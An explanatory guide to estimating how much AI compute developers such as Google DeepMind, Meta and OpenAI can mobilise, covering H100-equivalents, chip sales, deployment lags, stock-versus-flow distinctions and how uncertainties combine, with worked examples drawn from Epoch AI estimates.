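# How to estimate the compute and workforce an AI developer can mobilise

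## What is being estimated, and in what units

An AI developer is an organisation that builds large AI models, whether an independent company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a laboratory inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, or a state project. What it can achieve in a year depends heavily on its trained researchers, its computing power ("compute"), and how many copies of its own models it can run. Developers seldom publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them from chip sales, electricity use, spending, images of data centres, staff profiles and measurements of how fast chips run a model.

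Forecasters use such estimates in models of AI progress. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to a scenario of very fast progress, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. It broke that stock down by owner and by developer, whether the developer rents or owns the chips. Officials who decide which chips a company may export need a way to rank them. For the export debate, IFP, a think tank in Washington, compared Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips with the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American export thresholds, and with the newer B30A and B300. Governments also want to know how their country compares with others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about three-quarters of total AI supercomputer performance and China at 15%, but warned that a machine's location does not determine who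 uses it, since many customers work remotely.

Much of the public data comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which advises against using its chip ownership figures to value a company's assets.

### Chips, tokens and running models

AI chips are processors that do many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, Google has its own line, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the chips use in both training and inference. In training, the chips run text through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. In inference, they use the weights, unchanged, to respond to new input. SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip analysts, makes the same distinction in its glossary entry *AI inference*.

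Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. How fast a chip serves a model is usually measured in tokens per second, either per chip or per user. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a chip produces the most tokens in total when it serves many users at once. The number of copies a developer can run therefore depends on how fast it wants each copy to be.

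A model instance is a running copy of a model that works on its own stream of tasks. The same chips can train a model and then run it, so a developer that finishes a training run has the hardware for a large number of instances. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2024 that the resources used for training "can be repurposed to run millions of instances". *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how to make such counts, takes this passage as its starting point. Researchers and compute are separate resources, but the instance count is derived from compute. It equals the developer's total compute divided by the compute one instance needs, so any error in the estimate of total compute produces the same percentage error in the count.

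Comparing instances with people also requires a common unit of time. An instance can run for all 168 hours of a week, and a full-time employee works about 40. One instance running continuously therefore works as many hours as 4.2 full-time equivalents, though it may get more or less done per hour than a person.

### What a developer owns, rents, uses and could mobilise

OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents the rest from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. When Epoch AI counts chips by owner, it credits rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI's total is very small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chips by user and ranks OpenAI first, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Both counts can be right. The first is useful for working out which company's assets a tax on chips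 would reach, and the second for estimating how large a model OpenAI could train.

By contrast, a laboratory inside a large company uses fewer chips than the company owns. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the same date, while Google DeepMind used the equivalent of perhaps 1.6 million. Google rented many of its chips to outside customers, used others for search and advertising, and had not yet installed some.

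It is also not always clear which chips a developer "uses". Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, running them on chips that Microsoft controls and that OpenAI probably cannot move to research. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total and thinks including them might raise it by up to roughly 25%. For Anthropic, it includes the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic pays for that compute and records the revenue. This follows each company's accounts but makes the two totals slightly less comparable than they look.

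Mobilisable compute is the compute a developer could put to one purpose within a stated time, whoever owns it. An estimate means little without the purpose and the deadline. Within days, a developer can move chips from serving customers to research. Within months it can rent more, and over a longer period it can buy or build. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a 2026 agreement under which Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by xAI (now part of SpaceX) with chips equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. The agreement raised Anthropic's usable compute and lowered xAI's by the same amount, but an estimate based on ownership would show no change.

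Sold chips also do no work until a data centre switches them on. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running at that date; if it takes six months, about 12 million were. Anyone who estimates compute from sales has to state whether the figure counts chips sold or chips running.

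The same distinctions apply to people, though less data is available. A developer has employees and contractors, and it could recruit researchers from elsewhere if it had the money and time.

### Stocks and flows

A count of chips on 31 December is a stock. Spending, sales and operations performed are flows, which are measured over a period. The two are easy to confuse because companies often report flows as annual rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its running list of publications, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, "close to $40 billion on an annualized basis". The second figure is a run rate, the cost of a whole year at that quarter's pace. It would overstate what Anthropic spent in 2026 if spending was lower earlier in the year.

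A fast-growing fleet supplies far fewer chip-years over a year than its year-end chip count would suggest. Suppose a developer starts the year with 250,000 H100s and ends it with a million, growing at a steady percentage rate. Its average fleet over the year is (1,000,000 − 250,000) ÷ ln 4, or about 540,000 chips, so it gets about 540,000 chip-years of work. Multiplying the year-end stock by twelve months would give nearly double that. Dividing the year's rental bill by the price of a chip-year gives the average fleet, so treating the result as the year-end fleet would understate it by nearly half.

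### The H100-equivalent and the compute-year

Developers use chips of very different speeds, so a plain count of chips is almost useless. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion, and multiplying by the number of chips. (Eight bits is the length of the numbers the chip works on. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 does 1,299 trillion operations per second, so each one counts as 0.66 H100e. For a chip that cannot work in 8 bits, Epoch uses the 16-bit speed instead.

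Nvidia's datasheet lists an 8-bit speed twice as high as the figure of 1,979 trillion because it assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero that fall in a set pattern (NVIDIA, 2024). Another edition of the datasheet gives this speed as 3,958 trillion, which halves to 1,979 trillion without sparsity. That edition also lists 1,979 trillion for the 16-bit format, again with sparsity, so the comparable 16-bit speed is about 989 trillion. These figures are for the SXM version of the H100. The standard PCIe version reaches 1,513 trillion at 8 bits, so a fleet of those cards would count as about three-quarters as many SXM H100s.

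A compute-year is the work of one H100e running continuously for a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at peak speed:

1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²² operations

No developer gets that much, because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. If a chip sustains 40% of its peak (a figure chosen here for illustration), it performs 2.5 × 10²² operations in the year. Training in 16 bits halves the peak, so the same 40% gives about 1.2 × 10²². The theoretical figure can easily be five times the work obtained. This gap matters little for comparing two fleets that run the same kind of job, since both lose a similar share, but it matters a great deal for estimating whether a fleet could finish a particular training run by a particular date.

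Peak speed also leaves out much of what determines how well a chip runs a model, most plainly memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and counts as exactly one H100e, but it has more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports up to 1.9 times the H100's output on one 70-billion-parameter model. Wing VC is an investor and the figure is a best case, but the H200's advantage is not in doubt. Large models must also be spread over many chips, so the speed of the links between them matters. IFP also points out that Nvidia's Blackwell generation is much faster than the older Hopper chips (including the H100 and H200) in 4-bit arithmetic, an advantage that a unit based on 8-bit operations doesn't capture.

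*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that, by this index, a GB300, one of the Blackwell chips, has 8 times the serving capacity of an H200. In H100e, the GB300's close relative, the GB200, counts as only about 2.5. The choice of unit also changes the trend. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A weakness of the index is that it is calculated from specifications. When Epoch checked it against an actual model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

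H100e is a reasonable unit for the size of a fleet and a rough one for its training capacity, but it is a poor guide to how many instances the fleet can run. Two developers with a million H100e each could differ severalfold in the number of instances they can run if one has Blackwell chips and the other has Hoppers.

### Cohorts of chips and of people

Nobody can count all the working AI chips in the world, or all the people who could do AI research. It is easier to find out how many chips manufacturers sold in a given year, or how many people finished a doctorate in the field. A cohort is everything that entered in the same period, and a simple identity leads from cohorts to the stock:

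stock today = sum over all past periods of (additions in that period × share of them still present)

The additions are sales for chips and newly trained researchers for people. The survival share is the fraction of chips still in service, or of researchers still in the field. Epoch AI uses this method to infer what chips OpenAI rents. It assumes that OpenAI's additions each year resemble what Nvidia sold that year, after a short delay, and that the chips stay in the fleet for several years because OpenAI signs long contracts.

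The survival share matters less when the stock grows quickly. Suppose chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year and 5% of the chips drop out annually. The stock then settles at 1.61 times the latest year's sales. With a 10% loss it settles at 1.56 times, only 3% lower, because most of the stock is new and few chips have had time to fail. If cohorts of researchers instead grow by 10% a year, the stock is 7.3 times the latest cohort with a 5% annual loss and 5.5 times with a 10% loss, a quarter lower. A rough retirement rate is therefore enough for estimating chips for now, but how long people stay in the field is one of the main things to find out when estimating researchers.

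The identity also explains why two headlines seem to conflict. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) measures the stock of compute, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) measures the flow, the compute of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 after a surge in 2023. A surge in sales raises the stock quickly because the older cohorts are much smaller than the new ones. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the stock will slow towards the same rate. A forecaster who extends the 3.3-fold rate indefinitely is therefore assuming that sales growth will speed up again.

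### Floors, ceilings and combined errors

An estimate can be a floor, a ceiling or a central estimate, and quoting one as another causes much confusion. Meta's compute in 2024 illustrates all three. The company said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its most advanced models, so its AI laboratory had at least that much. Meta's whole fleet of 500,000 to 800,000 H100e is a ceiling, leaving aside anything it rented. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the laboratory had 45% of the fleet, with a 90% interval of 25% to 80%. The floor does not depend on the assumptions behind that estimate.

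Central estimates of this kind usually come from a Monte Carlo model. The estimator assigns probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain input. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the input ranges involve guesswork. The interval expresses what the estimator believes, given the model, and does not follow from the data alone.

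Most estimates multiply several uncertain quantities, such as a developer's power supply, the number of chips per megawatt, and the share of chips that go to research. Suppose the estimator knows each of these three to within a factor of 2, meaning that the 90% interval runs from half the central value to twice it. Many people would multiply the three upper ends and report the answer as good to within a factor of 8, which is far too pessimistic if the errors are independent. All three quantities would have to be badly wrong in the same direction, and the chance that all three lie above their intervals is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

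The right calculation uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition. Independent errors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares (for errors that follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale):

√[(ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)²] = 1.73 × 0.693 = 1.20, and e^1.20 ≈ 3.3

So the product is accurate to within a factor of about 3.3. At the growth rate Emberson gives, the world's stock of compute grows by about that much in a year.

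Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one dominates the total. If the estimator knows two of the quantities to within factors of 1.1 and 1.2, and the third only to within a factor of 2, the product is accurate to within a factor of 2.06. Knowing the first two exactly would only reduce that to 2.00, so further work on them would barely improve the estimate.

Relative uncertainty is smaller when estimates are added than when they are multiplied. Epoch AI puts Google's Nvidia chips at 0.95 to 1.58 million H100e and its TPUs at 3.07 to 4.55 million. Adding the two low ends and the two high ends gives 4.0 to 6.1 million. Epoch's model treats the two errors as independent, which gives a narrower range of 4.25 to 5.85 million. Epoch calls this a simplification, since one mistake about Google's total could push both figures in the same direction.

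The weak point of the whole calculation is the assumption that the errors are independent. If each pair of errors in the three-factor example has a correlation of 0.5, the product is good only to within a factor of 5.5. At full correlation, the factor is 8. Correlated errors are common in estimates of AI compute because there are few primary sources. Epoch's figure for Anthropic's power supply at the end of 2025, for instance, goes back to a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. If ten analysts start from that memo, their ten estimates still count as one piece of evidence. The geometric mean of two independent estimates, each good to within a factor of 2, is good to within a factor of about 1.6. If both estimates rest on the same source, their mean is no better than either one.

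An outsider can be fairly sure which of two developers has more compute without knowing either amount well, because some errors shift both estimates in the same direction. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies whose intervals for Nvidia chips overlap. Part of each interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, which raises or lowers both estimates together. If the total is held fixed, the overlap may disappear.

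## Starting from world chip sales and dividing them among developers

Chip sales are the best-documented quantity in this subject. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, publishes its revenue every quarter, and auditors check its annual accounts. It also has few rivals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which goes back to 2022, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. An outsider can therefore estimate the world total fairly well and then divide it among the chips' owners. The owners' shares must add up to that total, so evidence about one company also narrows the range for the others.

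The estimator turns the chip makers' revenue into numbers of chips, assigns the chips to owners, subtracts those not yet running, and works out what share of the rest a particular laboratory uses. Each step has weaker evidence behind it than the one before.

### From revenue to numbers of chips

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing and the rest from networking equipment. Epoch AI removes a few percent of the computing revenue for software and cloud services. It then splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives said on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia took in $11 billion from Blackwell chips. At Epoch's estimated price of $33,000 to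 $42,000 for a GB200, that comes to between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

Price is the least reliable input. Nvidia seems to have set no list price for a flagship AI chip since the A100, released in 2020, and large customers negotiate. Press reports also mix up bare chips with complete servers. SemiAnalysis put the 2023 price of an H100 at about $24,000 alone and about $34,000 as part of a server. Epoch makes its price ranges wide enough to cover this ambiguity.

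A remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provides a check on Epoch's model. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, but he counted each Blackwell's two dies separately, so the Blackwell figure is 3 million chips. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. Its Blackwell count is 15% below Huang's, and Epoch has several possible explanations but no firm one. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total is about 10.7 million H100e, only about 7% below the 11.5 million implied by Huang's figures.

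Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so they have no chip revenue to start from. For Google, Epoch uses the accounts of Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of TPUs and sells them to Google. Epoch estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, then divides that revenue by a price per chip, estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

Amazon is the hardest case. In its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI started from two data centres built by Amazon and Anthropic, which together had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. It guessed that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips, which implies a total of 2.6 million. Amazon's own figure, which Epoch AI cites in its later work, was 1.4 million by early 2026. The difference of 1.2 million chips is equivalent to about 0.8 million H100e, or 4% of what manufacturers had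 sold worldwide by the end of 2025. An error of that size hardly affects the world total, but it would badly distort an estimate of Amazon's fleet.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia regularly states what share of its data-centre revenue comes from "hyperscalers" or from the large cloud providers, but it does not publish how much each big customer buys. The share has been around half since 2024. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres, which in the United States are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI takes the large cloud providers to be the same companies without Meta.

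Epoch divides that half using estimates for 2024 from Bloomberg and Omdia, a research firm, which both put Microsoft far ahead of the others. Averaged and converted to shares of data-centre revenue, the estimates are 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

Epoch had no comparable estimates for 2025, so it relied on the fact that the shares must add up. In the analysts' earlier figures, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had 37% between them. Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four cloud providers together had less than 45%. Nvidia said they accounted for about 50% for most of 2025, so they had gained at least five points. Epoch attributed some of the gain to Oracle, whose capital spending had roughly tripled in a year, and about two points each to Amazon and Google.

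Epoch also used capital spending to correct Meta's share of Nvidia's sales, raising it from 11% to about 13%. If the share had stayed at 11%, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, when the company was building AI data centres as fast as it could. Finally, Epoch adjusted for discounts. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 5 to 10% less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys 3 to 6% more chips than the average price would suggest.

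Nvidia's sales alone give a misleading ranking because Google, Amazon and Microsoft each rely on a different mix of suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google first, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, mainly because of its TPUs. The five American hyperscalers together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to *Josh You*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's publications. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

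About a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to a group of owners that Epoch cannot break down, many of them smaller cloud companies. Dividing chips by owner will also become harder. Epoch assigns every TPU made up to 2025 to Google, but Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself and may end up with 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026.

Ownership data are most useful for laboratories inside companies that own chips. Estimating OpenAI's or Anthropic's share would also require knowing how much of each cloud company's fleet goes to each customer, which the cloud companies don't publish. For such developers, sales data are better used to set an upper limit on their compute.

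### From chips owned to chips running

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware, often to a firm that assembles servers rather than to the final owner. The servers then have to reach a data centre, and technicians have to install them. Epoch AI assumes that this takes between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the central value, but acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking.

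The best evidence comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. In early 2025 it told investors that about three months passed between a chip's delivery and its first revenue. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, it said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks" of getting access to the data centres. Epoch AI models CoreWeave's lag as falling from one quarter to about five weeks over 2025. The shorter figure also makes more financial sense, because CoreWeave added 260 megawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and storing the chips for that capacity for three months, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, would have tied up billions of dollars.

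Technical problems can delay installation across the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months, even though the cloud companies already had the servers. If such a problem persists, sales will eventually fall because customers will stop buying chips they cannot install. Healthy sales are therefore some evidence that there was no serious backlog a few quarters earlier, but little evidence about the current quarter.

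How much a given lag matters depends on growth. If an owner's fleet grows by a factor *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, the chips running today are the ones it owned *L* years ago, so:

share running = *g*^(−*L*)

Google's fleet grew 3.7-fold during 2025, from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e. If it grew at a steady rate and new chips took half a quarter to start running, 85% of the fleet would be running at the end of the year. The share would be 72% with a lag of one quarter and 52% with a lag of two. Epoch's central estimate is 69%, based on its estimates of what Google owned at each date. A company that bought the same number of chips in 2025 but started with a larger fleet would have a higher share running.

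Using one typical lag for every chip also introduces an error. Suppose that the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, and that two-thirds of chips are installed a year after purchase and the rest immediately. An estimator who assumed a one-year lag for all of them would conclude that 40% were running. The true figure would be 60%, because a third of the chips bought in the past year would already be running.

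The cohort identity also requires a survival share, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip lasts between three and six years. Its sales totals don't subtract retired chips, since retirements matter little while the stock grows quickly. In a stock that grows by a factor *g* each year, the share of chips older than *n* years is *g*^(−*n*). At 2.5-fold growth, 6.4% of chips are more than three years old and 0.4% are more than six, so assuming a three-year lifespan instead of a six-year one lowers the estimated stock by about 6%. But if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, chips older than three years would eventually make up 30% of the total, and estimators would have to account for how long chips last.

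Owners do retire some chips, as CoreWeave's case shows, but Epoch's retirement figures for CoreWeave are assumed rather than measured. CoreWeave had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, many of them low-powered models, and Epoch assumes that about half were gone a year later. For 2026, Epoch assumes no retirements, because customers still want the older chips.

### Google DeepMind at the end of 2025

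DeepMind is the fullest example of the method. Epoch AI multiplies three quantities:

4.98 million H100e × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

| Quantity | Central value | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Google owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | Revenue of Nvidia and Broadcom |
| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed deployment lag |
| DeepMind's share of running chips | 46% | 32–67% | One disclosure and much judgement |
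| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | Product of the three |

The 46% comes from splitting Google's fleet into the half that serves Google Cloud, its business of renting out computing, and the half that Google uses internally. DeepMind's models run in both. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's family of language models, to businesses, while the consumer version of Gemini and DeepMind's own research run on the internal half. Epoch's central values are:

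0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Only the even split between cloud and internal use comes from Google. Its chief financial officer said that around half of the company's computing for machine learning served the cloud business in 2025. Epoch uses a narrow range of 45 to 55%, although she did not say whether she was measuring chips, electricity or money.

Epoch infers DeepMind's 35% share of the cloud half from its competitors. Epoch thinks Google sells less AI to businesses than either Anthropic or OpenAI does. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference, so Gemini's business customers probably needed less than that too. Since the cloud half of the fleet was at most about 2 million H100e, DeepMind's share of it was probably under 50%, and Epoch gives a range of 20 to 60%. The DeepMind estimate therefore depends partly on Epoch's estimate for Anthropic, and if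 that is too low, the DeepMind estimate may be too low as well.

DeepMind's 57% share of the internal half involves the most guesswork. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as primarily shared AI research and development. That is nearly as much as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and DeepMind's chips cost it less because it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch infers that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for research, over half of the internal chips that were running. SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate, that 40% of all Google's compute goes to training at DeepMind. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, because it would take up four-fifths of the internal half and leave very little for search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini. Google's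 advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta uses a great deal of compute to choose which advertisements and posts to show. Epoch settles on a range of 40 to 80% of the internal half.

The number of chips is known to within a factor of about 1.17, the deployment lag to within about 1.26 and DeepMind's share to within about 1.45. The logarithmic rule for independent errors combines these into a factor of 1.59, which matches Epoch's interval. DeepMind's share contributes 63% of the squared error, the deployment lag 25% and the number of chips only 12%, so better sales data would hardly narrow the interval. If Google published DeepMind's exact share, the estimate would be good to within a factor of 1.33.

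The central value also changes noticeably with the assumed lag before chips start running, and nobody outside Google knows how long that lag is for its TPUs. If Google installed chips as quickly as CoreWeave apparently did in late 2025, about 88% of its fleet would have been running at the end of the year, and DeepMind would have had about 2 million H100e, more than Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI.

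Epoch has no statement from Google about its cloud business for the end of 2024, so it extends DeepMind's overall share back to that date using a range of 25 to 75%, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". It estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 214,000 to 775,000.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

The calculation for Meta's AI laboratory follows the same steps. At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 74%, or 1.72 million, were running. Epoch assigns 52% of the running chips to the laboratory and adds about 91,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have rented, for a total of 996,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

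Nearly all the uncertainty is in the 52% figure. The rest of Meta's AI chips run recommender systems, the models that select posts and advertisements for each user. These systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them plenty of compute. But Meta also spent 2025 hiring AI researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute".

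Neither fact gives the laboratory's share of Meta's chips. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that 50 to 60% of the chips went to recommender systems, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the laboratory received about half of the chips Meta added that year. Meta said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but this only weakly limits the laboratory's share, because core spending also includes everything unrelated to AI. If 70% of capital spending was for AI and the core business took 51% of the total, the 30% unrelated to AI could all have been core spending. That would leave 21% of the total for recommender systems, or 30% of the AI spending. Epoch's estimate of the laboratory's share, which it describes as "vibe-sy", is 33 to 80%.

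A more formal method would not improve on this, since the evidence is a few remarks and one broad statement about spending. The upper end of the laboratory's range, 1.64 million, is still below Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI, so it is fairly safe to say that Meta was not the leader.

### An earlier version of the estimates

In October 2024, Epoch AI published a simpler set of ownership estimates, which can now be checked against later data. It started from Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $111 billion between early 2022 and mid-2024, subtracted networking revenue, and treated every chip sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100. This gave a total of roughly 3 million H100e. The price of an H100 was very uncertain, with a range of $20,000 to $40,000. The geometric midpoint of that range, about $28,300, is close to the average prices Epoch now uses, $30,700 for 2023 and $28,200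 for 2024.

The estimates agree even more closely for Google's TPUs. The 2024 estimate was about 650,000 H100e in September of that year. Epoch's later model estimates 916,000 at the end of 2024, and puts Google's whole fleet one quarter earlier at about 71% of its year-end size. If TPUs grew at the same rate as the whole fleet, the later model also implies about 650,000 in September. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the earlier figure measured chips by their 16-bit speed and the later one by their 8-bit speed, and the earlier one also assumed that all TPUs were as energy-efficient as the TPUv4.

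The 2024 estimates were less accurate about the chips they left out. Epoch left out AMD's because AMD's quarterly revenue from AI chips was about 4% of Nvidia's, which Epoch judged too small to matter. It now estimates that AMD had sold 544,000 H100e by the end of 2024 and that Meta owned 220,000 of them, over a quarter of Meta's fleet. A supplier's share of revenue can be a poor guide to its share of compute, especially for an individual buyer. Epoch also left out Amazon's chips because it saw no public evidence that Amazon had installed them on a large scale, but a year later they made up much of Anthropic's compute.

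### The world total and how fast it grows

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total above 15 million H100e when Epoch launched its sales database on 8 January 2026. Epoch's figure for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million. Timing probably explains the difference. The first edition included Nvidia revenue only up to October, and at 3.3-fold growth a year, one more quarter adds about a third.

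Sales have kept rising since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined compute was 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and more than half of all the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

Epoch's two growth rates, 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and 2.5-fold a year since 2024, are more alike than the distinction between stock and flow suggests. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* presents the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total capacity, but he fitted the trend to the compute sold each quarter. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the same finding, gives the rate a 90% interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold.

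Most of the difference comes from the period measured. Epoch AI found that quarterly sales grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. One year at 6-fold and two at 2.5-fold multiply sales by 37.5, which averages 3.35-fold a year. This check is rough, because it compares end points whereas Emberson fitted a trend, but it shows that a single surge can account for the higher rate. That makes 2.5-fold the better starting point for a forecast. The world's stock of 8-bit capacity is already growing at close to that rate, having risen 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch has measured.

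Epoch sees some sign in the quarterly figures that growth is slowing further, but the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be temporary, because customers sometimes delay purchases while they wait for a new generation of chips, and Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

The choice of growth rate makes a large difference within two years. Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, growth of 2.5-fold a year gives 125 million by the end of 2027, while 3.3-fold gives 218 million. AI 2027, a scenario known for its very fast AI progress, projected a tenfold increase in compute between March 2025 and December 2027, or 2.3-fold a year, which is slightly slower than the growth Epoch has measured since.

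## Starting from a developer's own power use and spending

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so dividing chip sales among owners gives little more than an upper limit for either company. An outsider can do better by starting from the developer's own power use or spending, since each limits how many chips it can use. Neither method requires guessing the developer's share of a parent company's or cloud provider's fleet. That guess was the largest source of error in the estimate for Google DeepMind.

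The gain in precision is modest. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 extends a factor of about 1.3 either side of the central estimate, compared with about 1.4 for Anthropic and 1.6 for DeepMind. The drawback is the quality of the starting figures, which come from the developers themselves, leaks and rivals. Hardly any came from published accounts until Anthropic filed to sell shares in 2026.

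### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed several years of its compute, measured in electrical power. It published a bar chart showing 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Compute roughly quadrupled each year while power roughly tripled, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

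The conversion depends on whether the gigawatts measure a data centre's total power or only its IT power, the part that reaches the servers and network equipment. The rest is used for cooling or lost in the wiring. The ratio of total power to IT power, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), runs from 1.1 to 1.7 in Epoch's model. Epoch gives a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote it and partly because the other reading implies a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a fleet that small requires a PUE near 1.7. If OpenAI meant total power and its PUE was 1.37, the middle of Epoch's range, it would still have had about 1.27 million.

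Epoch then estimates the mix of chips with the cohort method, filling each year's added megawatts with chips in proportion to Nvidia's sales, weighted by power. If Nvidia sold a million chips that need 1,500 watts each and a million that need 1,000, the first kind would get 60% of the added power. With a deployment lag of one quarter, the chips OpenAI started using in 2025 are ones Nvidia sold between October 2024 and September 2025. A longer lag would replace some of the new Blackwells with older Hoppers.

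The last input is the power each installed chip needs. Epoch divides a server's power by the number of chips in it, which gives 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 watts for a GB200. It then adds 14% for other IT equipment, though that percentage is uncertain, with a range of 0 to 35%. The table shows the results for the chips that matter most here, including the Amazon and Google chips that Anthropic rents.

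| Chip | IT power per installed chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,211 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Google TPUs, v5 and later | varies | varies | 1,009 |

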